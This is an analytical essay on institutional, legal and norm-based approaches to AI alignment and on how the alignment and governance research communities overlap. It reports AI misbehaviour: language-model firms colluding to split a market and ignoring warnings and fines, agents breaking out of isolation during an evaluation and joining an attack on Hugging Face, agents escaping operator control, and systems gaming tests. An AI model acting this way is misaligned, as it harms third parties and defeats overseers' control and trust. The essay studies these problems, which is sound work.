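Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. After its training, someone puts a vase in its path. The reward doesn't cover vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract also covers only boxes would walk around the vase. She knows that she might have to pay for it, that her employer might fire her and other employers might hear why, and that she would feel ashamed. Lawyers call unwritten obligations like hers implied terms. Courts supply them when the parties disagree, and most people can predict them well enough to stay out of court.

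An engineer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but that would sometimes be wrong. If a worker is carrying boxes of equipment that trauma patients urgently need, she should probably let a vase break. If the vase is sacred to those patients, and they believe that breaking it will make recovery less likely, perhaps she shouldn't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore don't want developers to build in the values of one community. They want AI systems to learn to predict what the people around them would condemn, and to count that against an action. This differs from learning one person's preferences, because a norm is a pattern in how a group behaves.

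The analogy is weakest where the worker is punished for her mistake. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that external penalties "seem difficult to transpose to the AI context". They instead propose a counterpart of guilt, in which the system lowers its estimate of an action's value when it predicts that people would judge the action wrongful. But a trained model must make that prediction, and it is most likely to fail in unusual situations, which are the ones the designers forgot. The proposal moves the gap from the system's reward to its model of the community's judgments. The gap may well be smaller there, since people have written a great deal about what they condemn and nobody has listed everything a robot could break.

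### Models that follow the law

Statutes and court decisions are the most detailed record of what a society forbids, and language models can already read them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should comply rigorously with core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An agent would serve its employer loyally but refuse to break the law for them. Part of the concern is that a corrupt official could replace human subordinates, some of whom may refuse orders or talk to the press, with obedient AI agents that would do neither.

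Earlier scholars imagined translating a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because models can reason about laws in ordinary language. They also propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, which they compare to the invention of the corporation as a legal person.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes a broader field of research. Law can give AI systems rules to obey. Lawyers' methods of interpretation could also help a system reason about unclear instructions, and legal concepts could serve as models for the relationship between a system and its users.

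Suppose the manager of an American factory tells an AI agent to clean up the safety records before government inspectors arrive. He may want the files organized, or he may want the accident reports removed. A model trained only to carry out its user's intentions would try to work out which he meant and then do it.

A law-following model would rule out the second reading, because destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime. Courts often prefer a reading of an ambiguous contract that makes it lawful, and the model could likewise choose the lawful reading and sort and label the files without deleting any. An employee must obey lawful instructions and be honest with her employer, so the model would also tell the manager what it had done and ask before removing duplicates that the company might have to keep. If he answered that he wanted the accident reports gone, the model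 would refuse. It is less clear whether the model should then warn the inspectors, because the law often forbids people from taking part in a crime but does not require them to report it.

That case is fairly easy because the law is clear. When an agent works in several countries, one may require what another prohibits. Some laws are unjust, and a model that obeyed every law of a repressive state would help enforce them. Requiring the model to obey only a core set of laws reduces this problem, but somebody has to choose that set. Many crimes also depend on what the offender intended, and it is unclear how a court would apply that to a model. Legislators have barely considered some of the behaviour that worries alignment researchers, such as deliberately doing badly on a test.

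Knowing the law is also different from obeying it. A model could pass a law exam and still break the law when that helped it finish a task. Developers would have to train it to obey, and then show that it obeys when it doesn't suspect a test. Lawyers can therefore provide the legal content, but getting a model to follow it reliably is an ordinary alignment problem. O'Keefe and colleagues make a legal argument and *Legal Alignment* sets out a research agenda, but neither provides experimental evidence that models trained this way keep obeying the law under pressure.

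### Learning norms and choosing them

Much of what people expect of one another is not in any statute. In later work, Gillian Hadfield calls an AI system normatively competent if it can find out which rules apply in its surroundings, predict how people will judge an action, and behave accordingly.

Some experimental evidence suggests that simple agents can learn to follow and enforce rules from one another. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated agents that gathered berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison took effect slowly, so the agents had trouble learning what had harmed them. They learned faster when eating the poisonous berry was taboo and other agents punished those who ate it. The group did even better with a second taboo against a harmless berry,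 because the agents got more practice at enforcing rules. These agents were much simpler than a language model, and punishment worked because it directly lowered the reward they were learning from.

Developers can ask the public which norms to train into a model, instead of having it learn norms from its surroundings. Anthropic uses a method called constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and a model then judges which of two answers fits a principle better. Anthropic's staff originally chose these principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang et al., 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, let members of the public propose them.

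About 1,000 Americans used Polis, an online platform where people propose statements and vote on one another's, to decide how a chatbot should behave. They proposed more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained a model on it. They also trained a comparison model on a constitution that Anthropic's staff had written.

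The two constitutions overlapped by roughly half. The public one placed more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality, and making the chatbot accessible to everyone. The models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them similarly helpful and harmless. The public model showed less bias across nine social categories, including age and disability.

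This is good evidence that a company can use public input without making its product worse. It doesn't show whether the result was democratic. The researchers decided which statements to exclude and how to rewrite the others as principles, and Anthropic alone decided what to do with the model. People outside the United States, who also use such systems, had no vote.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, favour many legitimate centres of oversight over a single institution that decides for everyone, mainly because they fear paternalism. The group includes people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Under their proposal, communities could customise systems, and users would choose how far a system should guide them towards their own long-term goals. Local choice would reduce the risk of paternalism, but it would not help when one community wants a system to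 do something that harms another. People usually take such disputes to a common court.

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, have a more basic objection to putting principles into a model. They argue that training reduces the principles to a single score, which cannot represent people who disagree. They also expect capable systems to set their principles aside when these get in the way of a goal. They would instead put the rules outside the model, with penalties for breaking them.

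### A governance graph

Pierucci and colleagues borrow a distinction from the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom. A norm specifies who must do what and when, while a rule also specifies what happens to anyone who doesn't comply. By this standard, training and prompts give a model only norms, because nothing happens to the model if it disobeys.

A governance graph supplies the missing part. It is a public map of the statuses an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined and suspended, and the permitted moves between them. A file called the manifest contains the graph and the rules. A program called the Oracle checks public records for violations, and another called the Controller imposes the penalties. Neither needs to inspect the agents' internal workings. The penalties must outweigh what an agent gains by breaking the rules.

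*Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), tests this on collusion. Two firms, each run by a language model, make the same two products and choose how much of each to produce in every round. The more they produce in total, the lower the price. Each model is told to maximise its firm's long-run profit, and the models can't talk to each other. An earlier study by Lin and colleagues found that such agents often divide the market, with each firm taking over one product.

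In that study, a firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and its rival's costs could be the other way round. Each product's price was $100 minus 50 cents for each unit on the market. Under the textbook formulas, both products sell for about $63 if the firms compete. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, the price rises to $70 and both earn about 25% more.

Suppose one firm makes 80 units of its cheaper product and five of the other, while its rival does the reverse, a split that Lin and colleagues often saw. Each firm then has 94% of one market. Economists measure concentration by adding the squares of the firms' market shares. Here the sum is 0.89, compared with 0.54 under competition.

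1. The Oracle, an ordinary program with fixed limits, opens a case under a rule that firms must choose their quantities independently.
2. The Controller checks that the manifest allows a move from active to warned and that no waiting period blocks it. It then makes the move and records the evidence in a log that nobody can alter.
3. Before the next round, both firms receive a notice of the change. In one real run, a firm learned in round 5 that it was under review until round 11 and that it should diversify.
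4. If the firm carries on, the Controller fines it 35% of its profit for the round, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum of $200. Persistent coordination can lead to suspension, for instance for five rounds, during which the firm produces nothing.
5. If the market recovers for two rounds in a row, with concentration no higher than 0.65, the firm earns a credit that can lower its fine by one level.

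Whether a fine deters collusion depends on its size and the chance of getting caught. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues express this as pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance that collusion is penalized, S is the cost of the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. With the costs above, the extra profit is about a fifth of what a colluding firm earns. Counting one round at a time, a 35% fine removes the incentive if the firm pays it in at least 56% of the rounds in which it colludes. A 100% fine removes it if the firm pays in at least 20% of those rounds.

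### What happened in the simulated market

The experiment compared three conditions, which were the governance graph, a written ban on collusion in the prompt, and no rules. The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings, and ran each condition 90 times. They scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), using specialisation and concentration relative to a competitive market.

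| Rules | Mean score | Runs with severe collusion | Mean total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50% | 79,829 |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% | 76,711 |
| Governance graph | 1.82 | 5.6% | 66,815 |

The graph lowered the mean score in all six pairings. A permutation test across the pairings gives a p-value of 0.031, the lowest possible with six pairs. The written ban had little effect overall, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it (3.60 against 2.93).

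The agents read the rules but did not always follow them. Over the 90 runs, the Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the runs involved at least one enforcement action. The Controller suspended firms only 12 times and refused 244 further requests for suspension because the firms hadn't coordinated for long enough.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the fines. The notices also told firms in every round how they were doing and advised them to diversify, while the written ban never changed. A fourth group that received the notices without the fines would have separated the two effects. If the notices caused most of the improvement, the experiment is better evidence for frequent feedback than for punishment.

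The score, which is the researchers' measure of success, also misses one kind of collusion. If each firm made 30 units of both products, the same formulas would again give a price of $70, and each firm would earn about 4% more than under competition. But the run would score 0 because neither firm would specialise or dominate a market. The Oracle might still catch them, because it also looks for firms whose quantities stay unusually similar. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed limits and that a two-firm market leaves out a lot, such as contracts and new competitors.

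Pierucci and colleagues argue that institutions are easier to check than agents. A group of 100 agents contains 4,950 pairs, any of which might behave badly together even if each agent is safe alone. An auditor could instead check one graph once and then track each agent's standing. That would save a lot of work, but the auditor must also confirm that the penalties outweigh the gains from breaking the rules. Those gains depend on the agents' goals and their other options, so the auditor must still know something about the agents.

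### Institutions for larger groups of agents

Large groups of AI agents need more rules than a market with two firms, and developers already run such groups. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) begins with the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated during a security evaluation, but the agents found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and developed their own conventions and division of labour. About 700 then joined the attack to learn about the evaluation system. The agents had formed something like an institution, which made them more capable and more dangerous.

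Törnberg draws seven principles from research on human institutions and applies them to a scientific journal in which AI agents write and review the papers.

| Principle | Problem | Possible rule for the journal |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal provision of collective goods | Agents use shared resources without contributing | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others |
| Accountable and contestable authority | Editors may be biased or favour some operators | Editors must perform well to keep their authority, and authors can appeal |
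| Functional differentiation | One decision serves conflicting purposes | Reviewers judge whether a paper is sound separately from whether it is important |
| Epistemic pluralism and independence | Agents built on the same model share its errors | Reviewers come from different operators and, if possible, different model families |
| Institutionalised criticism and correction | Later work builds on mistakes | The journal rewards replications and keeps its record open to revision |
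| Human direction and delegated autonomy | Agents pursue goals that no legitimate authority chose | People set the research priorities and agents choose the methods |
| Institutional learning and adaptation | Rules have unintended effects | Researchers compare sets of rules and revise them under human oversight |

Some of these principles may conflict. Requiring reviews can produce superficial ones, and open records that help people hold agents to account can also help the agents coordinate. Törnberg therefore proposes experiments in which groups of agents with the same models, tasks and resources work under different rules. Researchers would measure what a group achieves separately from whether it keeps to its authorised goals, since rules that help it achieve more might also lead it away from those goals. Törnberg runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI agents that implements five of the principles,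 but he reports no results from it. His involvement is also a reason for other people to run the comparisons.

Wa Nkongolo describes full-stack alignment, an approach that would change human institutions along with AI. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman et al., 2025) proposes that AI systems use "thick" models of value, which distinguish what people care about over the long term from passing preferences and represent the social setting of a choice. A recommendation system with such a model might treat a person's wish to be a good friend differently from a late-night click on a video. The paper sets out a research programme and sketches applications, but it leaves open who would make a company use a model of value that lowered its profits.

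*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) proposes building an institution inside a single AI system. Five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, would compete for computing resources, and the rules module would penalize reckless exploration. People would still choose the modules and oversee the result. The argument rests on economic theory and Chai's own earlier papers. Chai concedes that no institution eliminates self-interest, and aims only to make misalignment disadvantageous, detectable and correctable.

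### If the agent has nothing to lose

Human institutions rely on facts about people that designers of AI institutions can't take for granted. A person has one body, one reputation and property that a court can seize. People are also roughly equal in strength. Thomas Hobbes observed that even the weakest person can kill the strongest by a trick or with help from others. Hardly anyone can defy everyone else for long, so a government can enforce its laws against almost any individual.

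A fine affects an agent only if it takes away something the agent is pursuing. In the simulated market, each model had instructions to maximise profit, which the Controller could take away. An agent trying to copy itself to another computer might lose all its profit and still keep trying. Penalties would still have to exceed the agent's gains to deter it, but no fine could meet that condition.

Törnberg points out that operators can also copy and replace agents, which weakens both reputation and sanctions. The governance graph begins with a warning that carries no penalty, so an agent that could return under a new name after every warning would never reach the fines. Törnberg would make identifiable people or organisations responsible for their agents and keep records of which model did what. This is a good solution when a careless operator can control the agents and fears a penalty, but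 it is much weaker once the agents have escaped the operator's control.

People follow rules partly out of guilt and concern for their reputation, but AI systems may lack reliable equivalents. Pierucci and colleagues would therefore rely entirely on formal penalties. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield notice the same difference, but they doubt that external penalties will transfer to AI and would build in something like guilt. That would work only if training succeeded, while external penalties work only as long as the enforcer is stronger than the agent.

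Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest a way to learn about an agent without punishing it. A badly aligned system loses more from human correction than a well-aligned one does, so a system's willingness to ask for help might be a sign of alignment. They note that a system could cheat by asking often about decisions where it loses little from correction and never about the ones that matter. The test would have to consider what the system asks about as well as how often.

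| Proposal | Why an AI system would comply | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield | It counts predicted disapproval as a cost | Theory from law and economics |
| Law-following AI and legal alignment | Developers train it to obey | Legal arguments and research agendas |
| Normative competence | It learns from other agents' punishments | Simulations with simple agents |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Developers train it on public principles | A comparison of two trained models |
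| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Breaking rules costs it profit | 270 runs in a simulated market |
| Full-stack alignment | It has a better model of what people value | A research programme |
| Törnberg | Rules reward good work and operators answer for their agents | Proposed experiments |
| Chai | Competition between its modules makes misbehaviour expensive | Theory |

Inequality of power is the harder problem, and none of these proposals solves it. In the simulated market, the agents could only submit quantities and notes, so they could not alter the log or attack the computer that ran the Oracle. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems had more options and used them to learn about the system that was evaluating them. A governance graph for agents like those would need the containment and monitoring that developers already use in training, and it would fail if those failed.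 Law-following AI avoids part of the problem because a model genuinely disposed to obey the law would not need enforcement, but this approach depends on whether alignment researchers can produce such a model and recognise it.

The proposals are more promising for systems that people can still contain, and researchers could test them with fairly few resources. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues plan to add more firms and let them communicate. Researchers would learn more by letting agents change their names, or by giving one agent a goal that fines don't affect, and measuring how much of the improvement remains.

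## How separate the two groups are, and who already does both

The simulated market needed people who understood both economic penalties and language models. The number of such people is hard to determine because the largest study of who works with whom compares two communities that differ slightly from AI governance and technical alignment, and headcounts classify organisations instead of individuals. But a few organisations clearly do both kinds of work, in different ways.

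### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used a keyword search and then a language model to select the 6,442 that were mainly about AI safety or AI ethics. Safety here includes alignment research, while ethics covers subjects such as bias, fairness and accountability.

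The study therefore measures the distance between safety and ethics, and is only indirect evidence about alignment and governance. The ethics keywords include "AI governance" and "AI regulation", so some governance researchers are in the sample, but the study groups them with people who measure bias in hiring software. The sample excludes anyone who publishes only institute reports or law articles.

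Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations among authors with at least two papers were within one community. Of the collaborations that included a safety researcher, 73.5% were within safety, and of those that included an ethics researcher, 68.2% were within ethics. Both figures are lower than the overall one because each includes all the collaborations between the communities but only one community's internal collaborations. The percentages imply that out of 1,000 collaborations, about 469 were between safety researchers, 362 were between ethics researchers, and 169 were between the two communities. If the same people had chosen their co-authors without regard to field, about half of the collaborations would have been between the communities.

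That is a large gap, but the calculation has no category for people in both communities. Roytburg and Miller classify 51% of these 4,564 authors as mixed because their papers matched keywords from both lists. The three percentages are exactly consistent with every collaboration falling into one of the three groups above, so the calculation seems either to leave out the mixed authors or to assign each to one side. Some of them may be mixed only in a weak sense, since a paper on racial bias that mentions "testing", a safety keyword, would match both lists. Even so, two communities that share up to half of their regular authors are less isolated than the headline figure suggests.

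The study's other main finding is that the link between the communities depends on very few people. Roytburg and Miller counted how many of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers pass through the researchers with the most collaborators. They repeated the count after shuffling the safety and ethics labels at random, and again after rewiring the links between authors.

| Authors with the most collaborators | Share of chains through them | With shuffled labels | With rewired links |
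|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

The abstract attributes the figure of more than 85% to 5% of papers, but the results are for authors. More importantly, shuffling the labels hardly changes the figure, because a few prolific authors connect the whole network. They would be on nearly as many of the chains between the two groups if authors were grouped by whether they were born in an odd or even month.

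The evidence on distance is also mixed. A chain of co-authors five steps long or shorter connects 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with the 21.5% that Roytburg and Miller would expect by chance. But it connects only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers are on average no closer to one another than to safety researchers. The study is good evidence that researchers prefer co-authors from their own community, but much weaker evidence that only a handful of people connect the two communities.

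### What companies and universities study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025, and classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. It defines governance research to include alignment, so its data can't show how far apart the two are, but they do show a division between employers.

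The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for high-risk uses and effects, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Among all generative AI papers, not just those on safety, only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers matched. After adjusting for shared authorship, they counted 53 university papers and eight company papers on misinformation. On behavioural risks such as persuasion and sycophancy, they counted 16 university papers and six company papers.

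A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and companies may study these problems without publishing the results. Still, Strauss and colleagues' explanation is plausible. Companies have records of how people use their models, but someone could use those records to sue them. Outsiders have to study incidents that reach the news or the few public collections of conversations. A governance researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier therefore needs data that only the developer has.

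Strauss and colleagues propose giving verified academics limited samples of this data, giving accredited auditors more under confidentiality agreements, and letting regulators demand what they need. If access is the main obstacle, this could bring the two kinds of research closer without anyone having to retrain or change employers. They also found surprisingly little co-authorship between the companies and the universities, so some of what looks like separation between fields may be separation between workplaces.

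### How many people work on each

One count from September 2025 found about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same person's earlier estimate for 2022 was 300 and 100. By these figures, non-technical work grew from a quarter of the total to almost half in three years, although part of that growth may come from the later list being more complete.

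The numbers are rough. They come mostly from organisations' websites, and the technical list includes one organisation twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. It lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but someone who works there put the number at about 18. The governance list includes a Cambridge centre with 25 people, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on the relevant risks. The count also misses university researchers who don't describe their work as AI safety, and many Chinese groups.

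No reliable count for all of 2026 seems to exist. In March, Olson (2026) roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working on safety at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people at most. The estimate doesn't separate alignment from governance.

New people still mostly enter through separate training programmes. An April 2026 review of hiring projected that research fellowships in AI safety would produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates this year. It found only 15 to 20 fellowships for governance and policy, which probably produce several hundred graduates. The jobs also have different practical requirements. Work on American policy usually means living in Washington, and some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. The same review found some signs that governance organisations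 badly want people who combine technical and policy knowledge, but very little public data on their needs.

Baker's 2022 post gave the only direct estimate of how many people do both, 8 to 15 full-time equivalents. That estimate is certainly out of date. METR and Transluce, which both started later, had about 46 people between them in the 2025 count. If even a third of those people fit Baker's description, they alone would match the top of the 2022 range.

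### Two teams under one roof

Five organisations with active technical teams appear on both lists in the 2025 count.

| Organisation | Technical safety | Governance and other non-technical work |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | 50 | 25 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 |
| Epoch AI | 5 | 20 |
| Center for AI Safety | 5 | 5 |

Together they employ 175 people, about 16% of everyone counted. The true share is probably higher, because the count lists Anthropic only under technical safety, though it also has people writing policy. But people with the same employer don't necessarily work together. At a frontier developer, one group may train a model to be honest while another writes the documents that regulators require, and the two may meet only when a launch is near.

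AISI accounts for 75 of the 175. It tests frontier models for the British government and also funds alignment research. Reuel and colleagues wanted more technical expertise inside the institutions that govern AI, and AISI is probably the clearest example of a government acquiring it. The European AI Office and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation are counted entirely under governance. That may reflect the counting method more than their work, since the European office has the power to evaluate models itself.

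AISI's testing and funding roles need similar knowledge but different judgements. Testers have to find out what a particular model can do now, often before a release date, while funders have to guess which methods will work on models that don't exist yet. The headcount doesn't show how many people do both, so describing AISI as two teams in one institute is safer than describing it as a single merged team.

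Some of AISI's work needs both skills. To write the safety case sketch based on debate, its researchers had to know what the training method could guarantee in theory and what a sceptical reviewer would need to see before accepting the argument.

Having both roles in one institute could also create a conflict of interest. Suppose AISI funds a new alignment method, and a developer later uses that method as its main reason for calling a model safe. The government's testers would then be judging a method their own institute had funded. AISI could prevent this by keeping the testers independent of the funders, but that need for independence would be a good reason not to merge the two teams.

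### MIRI's move from alignment to governance

MIRI changed fields instead of adding a second team. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided this assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 MIRI was working on alignment. In 2017 it began a new, engineering-heavy research programme, but by the end of 2020 its leaders judged that the programme had largely failed.

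In 2023 MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research. It gave two reasons. It had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of its staff had expected. It had also become more hopeful about politics, because the public and policymakers took warnings of extinction more seriously than it had predicted. At a US Senate forum that year, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, began by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI still considered a political solution very unlikely, but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work.

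In terms of Byrnes's formula, MIRI had lowered its estimate of b, the chance that adequate safety methods will exist in time. This judgement about alignment research, which people with no background in alignment would have had trouble making, led to a decision about governance.

One staff member dissented, arguing that research was what MIRI did best. The dissenter wanted MIRI to do technical work that would support regulation, such as work on safety standards and how to regulate using measurements. Outsiders also asked how a basic research institute would manage in politics. MIRI's Technical Governance Team has since done work close to what the dissenter wanted, including the verification papers it presented in Seoul.

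In its 2025 research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the MIRI team describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rates the risks of each. Under "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the ability to monitor and stop dangerous AI development, and later use it. Under a "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development everywhere. "Light-Touch" is close to the present, with private companies developing AI under little regulation. Under "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold back because rivals might otherwise attack their projects.

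| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful values or regimes locked in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The team prefers the first scenario and devotes most of the agenda to it. The ratings are the team's own judgements of how dangerous each scenario would be, not how likely anyone is to achieve it. This favours the off switch, since the team lists difficulty of implementation among its drawbacks. The ratings also depend on a view about alignment. Someone who thought a careful national project could probably align its systems would lower the first "High" in the second row, and the project would look less reckless. The team replies that an off switch would be useful even to people who doubt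 the alignment problem, because governments could also use it against terrorism and geopolitical instability.

Answering many of the research questions takes both kinds of knowledge. For the national project, the team asks what safety plan would let developers either build an aligned system or notice in time that their approach was too dangerous. It also asks which safety research the project should hand over to AI systems once they can do it. An alignment researcher would have to help answer both questions. In the scenario based on sabotage, projects must be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists but open enough for rival governments to see their progress and interfere. Working out whether such a level of security exists would take computer security experts as well as people who understand how governments react to threats.

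MIRI's draft treaty is the best example of work that needed both governance and technical expertise. Drafting it required writing obligations that states might accept and understanding why a limit of 16 H100 chips would matter to a developer trying to train a model across many small sites.

MIRI has shifted from alignment to governance more than it has merged the two. The 2025 headcount lists its theoretical alignment group as having closed in 2024. MIRI didn't simply move its alignment researchers into new jobs, since it was advertising for someone to lead the governance team when the agenda came out. The remaining work is technical governance in the narrower sense, in which engineers and policy researchers work on enforcement. Alignment research motivated the change and supplied some of the questions, but it is no longer most of the work.

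### Evaluators who do both in one project

METR and Transluce come closer to combining governance and technical alignment. Both appear in the headcount as purely technical, METR under evaluations and Transluce under interpretability, which shows how easily such lists miss work that combines the two.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol combines both kinds of work. Working out how to score the model's cheating was research on how models behave, while judging the model against OpenAI's Critical threshold applied a rule to a particular case. Splitting these tasks between two organisations would have been risky, because someone given only the standard time horizon of 11.3 hours might have applied the rule far too confidently.

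METR's staff combine the part of alignment research that studies models' behaviour with the part of governance that judges it, but METR doesn't have a regulator's powers or try to repair the models it tests. Its staff leave developing new training methods and writing laws to others.

Transluce builds tools that both developers and outsiders could use. Jacob Steinhardt's essay *building technology to drive ai governance* proposes technical ways to examine a model without exposing the company's secrets, one of the main disputes over audits. An auditor could run tests inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. Or the company could prove cryptographically that it ran a test correctly, without revealing the model. Whoever designs such a tool must know both what evidence an auditor needs and how to keep the rest secret.

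Transluce's six-week review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations also needs both technical and policy skills. Its researchers can judge the quality of a test by examining how it works. To judge coverage, they must ask which failures would matter to people outside OpenAI and whether anyone has tested for them. A good engineer could miss a whole category of harm. A policy expert might notice that gap but fail to see that an existing test for another harm was broken.

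These organisations are small, and most of their staff come from machine learning. They show that one team can do both kinds of work when the project is an evaluation. They are weaker evidence on whether this would work for liability law or the theory of how models acquire goals, since neither organisation attempts much work on those subjects.

### A shared place to publish

The International Conference on Machine Learning, where Reuel and colleagues had presented their position paper, hosted workshops on technical AI governance in 2025 and 2026, the second in Seoul. Bucknall said in May 2025 that the gap between what policymakers hoped for and what was technically possible had been narrowing in recent years, and the workshops are a modest sign of that. Researchers no longer have to present a paper on treaty verification as if it were mainly about making models faster or more accurate.

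Cankaya's prize-winning paper on re-running outputs shows why such a venue is useful. Few law journals have reviewers who could check its arithmetic, and an ordinary machine-learning reviewer might have thought its proposed treaty clause irrelevant.

A workshop is short and creates no jobs. This one takes place at a machine-learning conference, so governance researchers have to travel to the other group's meeting and write in its format. Roytburg and Miller want conferences to go further and create joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together and that use reviewers from both groups. That would increase the number of joint papers, though some authors might add a colleague's name just to qualify.

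The workshops could also provide better data than any of the studies so far. Someone could sort workshop authors into alignment researchers, governance researchers and people who have published in both fields, then count how often they write together. If nearly all the papers came from machine-learning researchers working with one another, the workshops would have introduced one group to a new subject without bringing the two groups together.

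## One field, or two that cooperate

Alignment and governance researchers can cooperate without becoming one field, and there are good reasons they might prefer to stay separate. Their problems may have little in common, and each group may lose something valuable by joining the other. The main reason to merge anyway is that the two groups misunderstand each other, sometimes about important things.

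### Different problems, different skills

In 2022 Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak started a research group in Prague to study "alignment interfaces". *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* defines an interface as the boundary between two systems with different goals, such as an AI and its developers, or the developers and their government. Most researchers work on only one interface. The group thinks problems at different interfaces may interact strongly. For example, a system that is good at persuading people could do exactly what its developers want and still upset a country's politics.

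Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, disagreed in a comment on the announcement. He considers the interface between developers and a single AI far harder and more lethal than any other. He wrote that the security problems developers must also solve, such as stopping employees from selling their code, have "nothing in common with the skills and art needed" to build an AI that doesn't destroy the world, and he said nearly the same about politics. He also suspected that people move into governance because it looks less unsolvable, and then wrongly present their work as progress on alignment.

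Yudkowsky did accept some dependence between governance and technical alignment. He thought governance could not succeed without a technical solution, but that good governance might leave the world better placed to use one if it appeared. Still, two fields can depend on each other's results without requiring the same skills.

Kulveit replied that AI will probably advance gradually, so politics will change a great deal before anyone builds a superintelligence. AI systems may do much of the alignment research inside companies while governments and the public try to influence it. Technical and political problems would then be hard to separate. Other commenters doubted that this was the real disagreement. One pointed out that slow progress doesn't guarantee that people can build systems weak enough to be safe and strong enough to help with alignment.

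The group's research plans contain a better answer. Many alignment methods assume that whoever an AI serves has consistent preferences. Suppose a company's three departments rank plans A, B and C. Sales ranks them A, B, C, engineering ranks them B, C, A, and legal ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three departments prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. An AI that tries to follow the majority has no stable answer until somebody chooses another way to combine the rankings. Engineers can build in whichever rule the company picks, but picking one is a question about institutions.

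Some alignment problems therefore include a governance problem, but many don't. Researchers can look for hidden goals in a model without settling how a company should vote, and for that work Yudkowsky's objection is strong. MIRI's later turn to politics doesn't weaken it much, because MIRI changed its mind about what was worth trying, which is no evidence that the skills are similar. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, a LessWrong post, quotes MIRI's 2024 call for an international effort by governments to suspend frontier AI research, an idea that Yudkowsky had dismissed as politically unrealistic two years earlier.

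### Trading results instead of skills

Few people are good at both machine learning and politics. Economists would normally advise the others to specialise and trade. Suppose an alignment researcher can finish six experiments or two policy papers a year, while a governance researcher can finish one experiment or five policy papers. A regulator can use an experiment only if it comes with a paper that turns it into a rule. If each researcher does both jobs alone, together they produce about 2.3 usable pairs of experiments and papers a year, compared with five if each specialises.

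These invented numbers leave out failures of communication. If a fraction q of the joint results are useless because the policy paper misreads the experiment, the specialists produce 5(1 − q) usable pairs. They still do better than the generalists unless q is above about 53%. If the difference in skills were smaller, a lower failure rate would cancel the advantage.

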